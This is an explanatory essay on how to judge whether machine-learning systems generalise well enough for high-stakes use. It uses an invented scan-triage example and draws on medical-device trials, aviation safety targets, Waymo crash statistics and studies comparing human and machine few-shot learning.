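# How to judge whether a data-hungry learning system generalises well enough for high-stakes use

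## What is generalisation, and why is it hard to judge when data are scarce?

Generalisation is how well a learning system performs on cases that played no part in its training. A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Given enough photographs of skin labelled with diagnoses, for example, it can begin to make diagnoses itself. If it generalises well, it will also be accurate for new patients. Anyone deciding whether to use a learning system, for instance in a hospital, a car or an aircraft, has to consider how well it generalises.

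Most of these systems are data-hungry, meaning they need many more examples than a person does to reach the same level of performance. According to *What is Few-Shot Learning?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), deep learning (learning with large, many-layered neural networks) typically requires thousands or millions of labelled examples. People can often learn from a handful, an ability called few-shot learning. The need for data causes the most trouble in high-stakes work, because the most important cases there tend to be rare.

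### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A company has built a scan-triage tool, a program that reads medical scans as they come in and flags suspected cancers so that a radiologist looks at those first. The developers trained it on 20,000 scans from three hospitals. They then tested it on 2,000 other scans from the same three hospitals, with this result:

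| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Healthy | 180 | 1,620 | 1,800 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, here 190 of 200, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears, here 1,620 of 1,800, or 90%. Medical researchers report the two separately because a tool that never flagged anything would be correct on 90% of these scans but miss every cancer.

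A fourth hospital, where 1% of scans show cancer, now wants to use the tool. Its acceptance target, the performance level it set in advance, is that the tool misses at most 8% of cancers. The tool missed 5% in the test, so it nominally meets the target. Most of the difficulty lies in judging how well that result predicts the tool's performance at a hospital that supplied none of the scans.

### Fitting, tuning and testing

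The tool is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, these numbers are arbitrary and the output is useless. At each training step, the program takes a scan from the training set and computes a score for cancer. A loss function expresses the mismatch between this score and a doctor's label as a single number, the loss. The learning algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. After many passes through the training set, the average loss is low.

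A low average error on the training set does not show that a system generalises. A program that merely stores all 20,000 training scans with their labels and looks up the answer makes no errors on those scans, but it cannot label a new one. Fitting the accidental features of the training examples at the expense of the underlying pattern is called overfitting, and large networks have ample capacity to do it. Guedj (2026), a machine-learning professor at University College London, points out in the lecture *On generalisation and learning* that networks trained on massive data sets reach zero training error, which suggests overfitting to a statistician, yet often have remarkably low errors on test sets. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a perfect training score whether a system is excellent or no better than the lookup program.

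Some notation makes the problem exact. Let h be the fitted system, let (xᵢ, yᵢ) be the n training examples with their correct answers, and let ℓ be the loss. Guedj then distinguishes the training loss from the population loss, the average over all the cases that the same source could produce:

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)  and  L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

The generalisation gap is the difference L(h) − L̂(h). A buyer cares about L(h). The developers can calculate L̂(h) from their own files, but they don't know the gap, which for the lookup table is the entire error. One approach is to prove a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on the gap. The more common approach is to estimate L(h) directly on a test set of fresh cases.

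Developers tune a system between training and testing it. They usually build many versions, with different numbers of layers or different settings of the learning algorithm, and keep the one that does best. According to *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024), the standard way of dividing data for this practice comes from a 1996 textbook by Brian Ripley. Ripley assigned one set of examples to fitting the parameters (the training set), a second to tuning choices such as the size of the network (the tuning set), and a third only to assessing the finished classifier (the test set).

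The tuning and test sets are kept apart because the best score on the tuning set is partly luck. Suppose a team builds fifty equally good versions of a network and scores them all on the same tuning scans. The scores will vary by chance, so the highest will overstate how good that version is, and the overstatement grows with the number of versions compared. Only data that had no influence on the choice can give a fair estimate. A team can easily lose this protection by altering the network after a disappointing test result and testing again on the same scans, which turns the test set into a second tuning set.

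### What a test score assumes

We can go from "95% of these 200 cancers" to "about 95% of future cancers" only if we assume that test cases and future cases come independently from the same distribution. Statisticians call this assumption i.i.d., short for "independent and identically distributed". The distribution describes which cases occur and how often, including patients' ages, tumour sizes and makes of scanner.

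Cases are not independent when they share a source, such as the same patient. Two scans of one patient resemble each other, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the system can score well by using features of that patient that have nothing to do with cancer. *Artificial intelligence to enhance clinical value across the spectrum of cardiovascular healthcare* therefore recommends keeping all data from one patient on the same side of any split. Dependence also makes a test set effectively smaller, since 2,000 scans of 500 people carry less information than 2,000 scans of 2,000 people.

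The other half of the assumption, that the distribution stays the same, holds well enough for the three original hospitals if the developers divided the scans at random, because the test and training scans then come from the same machines, technicians and referral habits. A random split can't show whether the assumption holds at the fourth hospital. Any difference between the conditions the data came from and the conditions of use is a distribution shift. One shift is visible before anybody uses the tool, since cancers made up 10% of the test scans but make up 1% of the scans at the fourth hospital. Others may be harder to see, such as an unfamiliar scanner, or patients who come in earlier with smaller tumours. A shift can also happen within the same hospital. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the FDA, the US medical-device regulator,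 warns that the systems that feed data to a device can change over time, and that users may not notice.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Disorders*, a 2026 review of systems that diagnose diseases of the voice box, reports studies in which accuracy and sensitivity fell by about 10 to 30 percentage points in some cases when researchers tested a system on a database other than its own. Those systems deal with a different organ and a different kind of data, so the findings don't predict how the scan-triage tool will perform, but they give a sense of how large a fall can be. If the tool's sensitivity fell by 10 points, it would miss 15% of cancers, nearly twice what the fourth hospital allows.

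Some official definitions of generalisation exclude this problem. In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines generalisation capability as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. EASA considers data from another time or environment likely to be "out of distribution" and covers them separately, under robustness in adverse conditions. By this definition, the tool could generalise well and still fail at the fourth hospital. The wider definition, which includes any case outside the training set, is closer to what the hospital needs to know.

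Engineers try to limit the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving. EASA asks for a set of operating parameters, each with its range and its distribution within that range. For the scan-triage tool, the parameters might include the patient's age, the scanner model and the radiation dose. A hospital can use an ODD to decide when not to use the tool. The ODD gives much less assurance that the tool will work inside the limits, because a condition can lie inside them and still be very rare. EASA calls a situation an edge case if it is rare on one parameter and a corner case if it is rare on two or more at once, such as a very young patient on a seldom-used scanner. In practice, as Stefani (2026) observes of aviation, an ODD is often just a list, which does not show that anyone tested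 the system across all the conditions it covers.

### The trouble with the word "validation"

"Validation" means different things in different fields, so a hospital that is truthfully told a tool "has been validated" may learn very little. Machine-learning researchers follow Ripley, who called the tuning set the validation set, and treat validation as a stage in building the system. Clinicians mean a test of the finished product. Engineers and device regulators, including FDA, use the word more broadly for objective evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. In draft guidance, FDA asks manufacturers not to use it for training and tuning. EASA's list of definitions mixes two of these senses. Its "validation data set" is used for tuning, but its entry on independence mentions "validation activities" in the engineers' sense, as a check on requirements.

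Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) measured this confusion in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*. They read 201 papers on deep learning for medical images and found that "validation" meant tuning alone in 118, testing alone in 74, and both in 9. The share that meant tuning alone was almost identical in medical journals (58.8%) and in others (58.3%). Of the 201 papers, 68 did not test on held-out data at all. Walston and colleagues cite a well-known 2016 paper on detecting diabetic eye disease that used "validation set" for its final test data, while a later team that reproduced the work used the same term for its tuning data.

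The terms "tuning set" and "test set" avoid most of this, but "external validation" is too well established to drop. It means testing a finished system on data from places or periods that played no part in building it. A test on held-out scans from the original hospitals, like the one in the example, is internal, however carefully the developers kept those scans apart. Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, cite a review of 152 machine-learning studies in health care in which 87% had internal validation only. Walston and colleagues class test data from a later period as external, whereas *From assistant to collaborator*, a 2026 review of AI in kidney care, counts a split by date within one institution's data set as internal. It is therefore safer to ask where and when the test cases came from than to rely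 on either label.

### Rare events and two shortages

The fourth hospital wants assurance. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines this as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved" (quoted in slides by NCC Group, 2026, a security and safety consultancy). By this definition, assurance applies to a specific claim about a system, not to the system in general. Here the claim is that the tool will miss at most 8% of cancers at this hospital.

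Claims of this kind are usually about rare events, because those events cause the harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (2023) describes them as having a disproportionate influence compared with typical events, and adds that their scarcity in a data set can bias a learning algorithm's output. For example, if 1% of training scans show cancer, a system that calls every scan healthy has an error rate of only 1%, and nearly all of the average loss that training reduces comes from healthy scans. Developers can correct for this by giving the cancer scans extra weight, but that adds no new examples of cancer to learn from.

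The same scarcity also affects testing. Sensitivity is calculated only from the scans with cancer, so the 95% figure rests on just 200 of the 2,000 scans. Automated driving is an extreme case. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine-learning components, states that it is infeasible to demonstrate safety for rare road events by mileage alone.

People often confuse two kinds of data shortage. A system may have too few examples of rare cases to learn from, which makes it likely to perform badly on them. Its assessors may also have too few of these cases to test it on, so nobody knows how well it handles them. Suppose that one cancer in a hundred is an unusual type, and that cancers were as common in the training scans as in the test scans. The tool then had about 20 examples of the unusual type to learn from, while the assessors have about 2. With two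 examples, the only sensitivities they can observe are 0%, 50% and 100%.

The distinction between learning and testing matters because most remedies help only with learning. Better sample efficiency, meaning better performance from the same amount of data, might let a future version of the tool learn the unusual cancer from five scans, but developers would still need many more than five to find out whether it had. Adding slightly altered copies of rare scans can help training, but ten altered copies of one cancer in a test set still provide evidence about only one cancer. The two needs also compete, since a scan used for training can't then be used for a fair test. This hardly matters for a common condition, but with a rare one the developers may have to choose between improving the system and finding out how well the current one works.

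Conversely, if a large archive of the unusual cancer came to light after the developers had finished, the assessors could measure precisely how weak the tool is on that cancer, although the tool itself would not improve. They could then tell the hospital not to rely on it for that cancer, which they can't do with only 2 cases.

At the fourth hospital, the pressing shortage is of data for checking the tool. The hospital would need about 20,000 scans, as many as in the whole training set, to collect 200 cancers, the number in the original test. Somebody would also have to establish the true diagnosis for the scans that the tool did not flag, because any missed cancers would be among them.

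## How good does the system have to be?

The fourth hospital will accept a tool that misses up to 8% of cancers, but it hasn't explained why it chose 8% rather than 2% or 20%. People who approve high-stakes systems usually set such a limit by working back from the harm a failure would do, agreeing on a target before a trial, requiring the system to do no worse than current practice, or comparing it with a human doing the same job.

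### Working back from harm

Aviation engineers start with the consequences of a failure. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes sorts failures into classes by their effect, and sets a lower permitted probability for each more serious class:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
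| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

Rule-makers derived the last figure from the historical accident rate. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. That gave an allowance of one per ten million flight hours for all systems together. The rule-makers assumed an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

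A target like this has the advantage that a critic can dispute each step, but nobody can confirm a rate of one in a billion by running a system and counting its failures. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups. This doesn't work when a neural network misreads an unusual input, because no part has broken.

If the hospital based its target on how much harm it could accept, it would count missed cancers per scan. At this hospital, 10,000 scans contain about 100 cancers, so the 8% target allows about 8 missed cancers. In a clinic where 10% of scans show cancer, the same target would allow 80 missed cancers per 10,000 scans.

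### A goal fixed before the trial

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a doctor reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that helped it become the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. The trial's goals, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand, were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%.

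The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten primary-care practices. Practice staff with four hours of training took the photographs for IDx-DR. Expert photographers then took wider and more detailed images, which a specialist reading centre graded to establish the true diagnosis. An outside firm held the locked software so that the company could not change it during the trial. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the disease, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them. In the planned statistical analysis, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

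Both figures are above the goals, but the true sensitivity could be below the 85% goal, because the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The formal test of success only required the data to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Another 40 patients had no grade from the reading centre. If IDx-DR had been wrong about every one, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which misses the goal but still passes the formal test.

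A hospital therefore has to decide whether the measured figure or the lower end of its interval must reach the target, and what kind of test counts. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set, about ten points more than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the lower clinic figure to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by newly trained staff, and a less selective choice of patients.

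A fixed goal is simple to apply, but the number can be hard to defend. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute their 85% sensitivity goal to expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Compared with those results, 85% looks demanding, which raises the option of using current practice as the target.

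### No worse than current practice

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI support in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software in MASAI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and helped the radiologists decide. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared the trial's two arms by their interval cancers, which are cancers found between scheduled screenings. Many interval cancers are tumours that grew after the scan, but an arm whose readers overlook more cancers should still have more interval cancers.

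Finding no significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good, since a small trial can easily overlook a large difference. A non-inferiority trial deals with this by fixing in advance the largest worsening that would be acceptable, called the non-inferiority margin. The new method passes only if the whole confidence interval stays within the margin. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the condition was:

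upper 95% limit of (interval-cancer rate with AI ÷ rate without AI) < 1.20

epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives the result for all 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI arm passed, though not by much. The data fit a fall of a third in interval cancers, but they also fit a rise of 18%. Even in a trial of this size, the comparison rests on only about 175 interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%.

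The choice of margin is a value judgement. A 20% margin on a rate of 1.76 per 1,000 is about 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened, and somebody had to decide that the benefits, which include less work for radiologists, justified risking that many. With a margin of 10%, the system would have failed the test on the same data.

Such a target also inherits the faults of current practice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme, which detected only about 70% of cancers despite double reading. Standards can also slip if each new system only has to match the one before it. If three successive replacements each raised the interval-cancer rate by 20%, the total increase would be 73%.

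### Comparison with human drivers

Developers of driverless cars compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. The best-known figures are those of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its latest peer-reviewed crash-rate paper is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The company's own figures now extend to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

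| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row rests on about 3 crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 58.

These comparisons are fair only if crashes are counted the same way on both sides, and in the raw data they aren't. Operators of driverless cars in America must report any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight, whereas the human figures come from police reports. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%, so Waymo's rate would still be much lower. Waymo makes no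 such correction for the other two outcomes, which if anything favours the human drivers.

A more basic mistake is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for the fleet. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, while the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Dividing the number of human crashes by the miles driven would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

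Location matters even more. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, after weighting for the districts where Waymo's cars drive. A system with 3 injury crashes per million miles would be less than half as dangerous as the average driver in San Francisco but about 50% more dangerous than the average driver in Phoenix.

### Which human?

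Waymo's benchmark is the average of all driving in the area, including driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for estimating how the cars change road safety today, but it is less useful to a passenger whose alternative is a sober taxi driver. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company aimed for a benchmark based on "a nominal safe driver's behavior". But nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

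Insurance claims allow a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers, and still 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars with modern safety aids. Professional drivers are another possible standard. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. They found that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise, then its competitor, had many more. The data covered only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, but the difference between the two is a reason not to treat one company's record as evidence about another's.

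British law sets the standard for self-driving vehicles above the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that average drivers include people who are impaired, distracted or not always careful. The Law Commissions, two law-reform bodies, had earlier considered two other standards: matching a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer overall than the average driver.

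"Careful and competent" is still open to interpretation. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a much more expert driver as its standard, one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The Department for Transport proposes to judge vehicles by their behaviour, such as whether they anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather. It rejected a numerical target, partly because Britain will have too few driverless cars to produce significant results in the short to medium term, and partly because crash statistics are available only after a vehicle is on the road. An examiner can check behaviour before approval, but only later crash data can confirm the department's prediction that cars which behave this way will also crash less.

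### What an average can hide

A system can be much better than people on average and still be worse at some things, or fail in ways that people don't. Waymo's improvement is very uneven. By Waymo's count, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, so front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The figures include collisions regardless of fault, so they don't show how many times another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

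*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every American operator of automated driving systems (ADS) that reports to NHTSA. This method needs no mileage data, so it can cover companies that publish none. It can show an unusual pattern of failure, but not whether crashes have become rarer.

Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that its cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Past averages also can't reveal the risk of a faulty software update, which, unlike one person's bad habit, can affect a whole fleet on the same day.

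If the only aim is to reduce total injuries, a better average is enough, even if some people are worse off. The objection is that those people would bear extra risk for others' benefit, usually without having agreed to it. Under the British draft's middle position, self-driving vehicles should improve safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Waymo would do well on this test, since its figures show injury crashes down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

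An average can reveal little about a small group. If one cancer in a hundred is of the unusual type, the scan-triage tool could miss every one of them and its overall miss rate would rise by at most one percentage point. A hospital that cares about those patients needs a separate target for them, and enough cases to check whether the tool meets it. With too few cases, a finding of "no significant difference between groups" can be weak evidence that the tool works equally well for each group. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on the accuracy of IDx-DR, but only 12 of the 819 people they analysed were Asian.

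### Is better than average good enough?

*The Enemy of Good*, a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, makes the best-known case for a low bar. Kalra and Groves modelled road deaths if driverless cars were allowed into general use once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and if they were held back until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in some it led to more than half a million extra deaths. In the short term, the early policy saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

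One reply is that careful drivers could be less safe if they switched to a car that is 10% safer than average, because the average includes drunk drivers. Another is that the policy only works if somebody can tell a car that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous before it goes into general use. This takes far more evidence than confirming that a car is 80% safer, and Cruise's record in San Francisco shows that a company can operate driverless cars on public roads with a crash rate well above that of human drivers.

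A low bar could also reduce public trust. The Department for Transport cites survey research by DG Cities which found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase support for automated vehicles. If a low standard puts people off, early approval may not lead to the widespread use that would save lives. The department still decided against a higher standard because it expects the extra requirements to delay the cars and their safety benefits, which is much the same as RAND's reasoning.

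I think the replies are right about unproven systems, but they don't justify holding out for near-perfection. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark across all its cities, which is beyond RAND's 75% bar, although its reductions in Phoenix (71%) and Los Angeles (65%) fall short of it. RAND also modelled deaths, for which Waymo has no separate result. The dispute therefore matters most for newcomers with short records. How good a system has to be also depends on what people would have without it. In the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, so for many of them the alternative to IDx-DR is no examination.

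### Two ways to justify the 8% target

The hospital could base its target on how many cancers its own readers miss. If it doesn't know, breast screening provides a rough substitute. In the arm of MASAI without AI, screening failed to find 26.2% of cancers. That figure would make a very lax target, because many of those cancers were not yet visible. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. They found visible signs of cancer in 37 of them, or 31.1%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all cancers that readers could have seen but missed:

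0.262 × 0.311 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

On this reasoning, the tool must not miss more cancers than readers overlook now. The estimate is rough because it combines results from two countries and because signs of cancer are easier to spot when someone is looking for what an earlier reader missed. If the hospital counts only cancers visible on the scan, readers miss about 10%, so a limit of 8% is slightly stricter than current practice.

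The other justification weighs missed cancers against false alarms. Scans are read in order without the tool, which moves the ones it flags to the front of the queue. Each cancer it flags is therefore read earlier, but each false alarm takes up a place at the front. Suppose the tool just meets the target and keeps its specificity of 90%. In 10,000 scans, it would flag 92 of the 100 cancers and 990 of the 9,900 healthy scans, or nearly 11 false alarms for every cancer. If the hospital considers the delay from one missed cancer to be as bad as 11 false alarms, 92% is about the lowest sensitivity at which the tool is worth having.

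This second argument depends heavily on the exchange rate. If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, the tool is worth having even if it catches only half of the cancers, because each cancer it catches outweighs more false alarms. A false alarm here only means that a radiologist reads a healthy scan early, so a rate of 20 or higher seems plausible. In that case the argument would show only that the tool is better than nothing, and the hospital would have to justify the 8% by comparing it with its radiologists' own miss rate.

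## How do people and machines compare in learning from few examples?

A person can usually learn a new category from far fewer examples than a machine with no earlier training. A machine that has already had extensive training can also learn something new from a few examples, so the gap depends on how much earlier learning a study counts. The comparison matters for approval because examiners let people drive or practise medicine after tests that cover only a small part of the job, and it would be convenient to approve machines the same way.

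### Handwritten characters

The best-known test of few-shot learning uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn 20 times. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published it in 2015. A participant sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong at most 4.5% of the time, and could perhaps have done better, since they answered quickly and earned nothing for accuracy.

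The three researchers also wrote a program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which had an error rate of 3.3%. BPL treats a character as instructions for drawing it with pen strokes that other characters may share. From a single image, it infers which strokes probably produced the character, then calculates which of the 20 candidates the same instructions would most plausibly produce. The researchers had first trained it on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, with recordings of the pen movements, so it had already learned which strokes are common and how they vary.

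Neural networks needed much more of this background training. In a progress report, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, gave these error rates:

| System | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% | – |
| Simple neural network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% | 6.0% |

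A prototypical network averages the examples of each category and assigns a new image to the category with the nearest average. Rotating every character by quarter turns gave the network four times as many characters to train on, and its error rate more than halved. But most people know only one or a few alphabets, so the results from training on five alphabets are the closest to human experience. In those results, the prototypical network was wrong about seven times as often as BPL.

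Many researchers then switched to an easier version of the task, in which the candidates come from different alphabets and so look less alike. In *OmniPrint*, Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) described recent results on Omniglot as almost perfect and built a harder replacement. Yet *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reports that Omniglot's creators considered the original task still unsolved by networks that did not rely on heavily expanded training data. These claims can both be true because they refer to different tasks and different amounts of training.

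BPL learns efficiently because its designers built in the knowledge that people draw characters with a pen, stroke by stroke. That knowledge helps only with drawing. Nobody has an equally compact account of how a tumour produces a shadow on a scan, so the developers of the scan-triage tool could not copy the method and had to let a network find the patterns in 20,000 examples.

### Video games

Video games let us compare how people and machines learn to act. The standard benchmark of the 2010s used old Atari games, and a program typically practised each one for about 900 hours. Lake and colleagues point out that people can learn a new Atari game in minutes.

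In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much of this speed comes from what people already know. They began with a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people played it without instructions and finished in about 3,000 key presses on average. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the pictures and needed about 6,500. A learning program took about 4 million for either version. Removing the pictures' meaning cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

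For a larger game, the researchers recruited 120 people for each version and hid one kind of cue at a time:

| What the players could not use | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 1.8 minutes |
| Meaning of objects (plain blocks instead of keys and spikes) | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces and ladders are usable | 4.7 minutes |
| Similar looks for things that behave alike | 7.6 minutes |
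| Which things are objects at all | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The learning program did about as well without most of these cues as with them, which suggests that people found the altered games harder because the games no longer matched what they knew, not because they looked more complicated. This check is imperfect because the larger game was too difficult for any learning program of the time, so the researchers used a smaller one and averaged only the runs in which the program succeeded.

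Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another of their games, people went straight to a princess and ended the game, while a program that moved at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much.

Newer programs need far less than 900 hours of play. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, gets the equivalent of two hours at each Atari game and on average scores more than twice as much as the human reference players. It builds a model of the game from this experience and uses the model to try out moves in advance, which replaces much of the practice with computation. It still does badly at some games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time to find one. In those games, it is especially useful to guess, as a person would, that a key opens a door.

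### Words and instructions

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of twelve. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 100,000 times as much. However, the two end up with different abilities. Few twelve-year-olds can write working code in several programming languages, as language models can, but children also learn physical skills, such as tying their shoes, that language models don't.

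The annual BabyLM challenge limits models to 100 million words of training text, roughly the amount a person learns language from. In the first round, in 2023, the best entries scored higher on the organisers' language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024, scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training, so more computation can apparently make up for some missing text. The tests cover grammar and basic understanding, so they don't show that a model could learn medicine from so little text.

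Making the models larger wouldn't close the gap either. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 how a language model's loss L depends on its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation optimally between size and data, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so the last term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the loss. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text, whereas a child needs 100,000 times less. The formula describes one way of training, and extending it to infinite size is speculative, but it suggests that people learn language in some way that bigger models of the same kind would not reproduce.

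People were long better than neural networks at combining familiar parts in new ways. Someone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns the word "jump" can immediately "jump twice". In 2018, Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on thousands of such commands, but showed them "jump" only on its own. The networks got only about 1% of the new combinations right. By 2022, Zhou and colleagues had solved the same set of commands with at least 99% accuracy using a large pretrained language model. They did this by putting 14 examples in its prompt and having it break each command into steps.

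Lake and Baroni showed in 2023 that even a small network can learn new rules from a few examples. They trained one on a long series of tiny invented languages, each with different rules, so that it practised working out new rules from a few examples. It then did about as well as people, who gave the correct answer in about 80% of cases. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* similarly describes a network that, after practice on 12,000 related tasks, could identify combinations of colour and animal that were not in its training, such as a green giraffe. Learning from a few examples appeared only after a great deal of slower learning.

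### ARC-AGI-3

One recent comparison uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, an American non-profit. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, which removes many of the cues that helped Dubey's players. The games still rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and bounce off each other.

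The benchmark measures how much experience a player needs, by counting actions. A machine's score for each level is

(human actions ÷ machine actions)²

with a cap for machines that are much faster than people. If the human figure is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes tests in which 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this selection, so it doesn't describe the average person. The human figure in the formula also comes only from people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates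 that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

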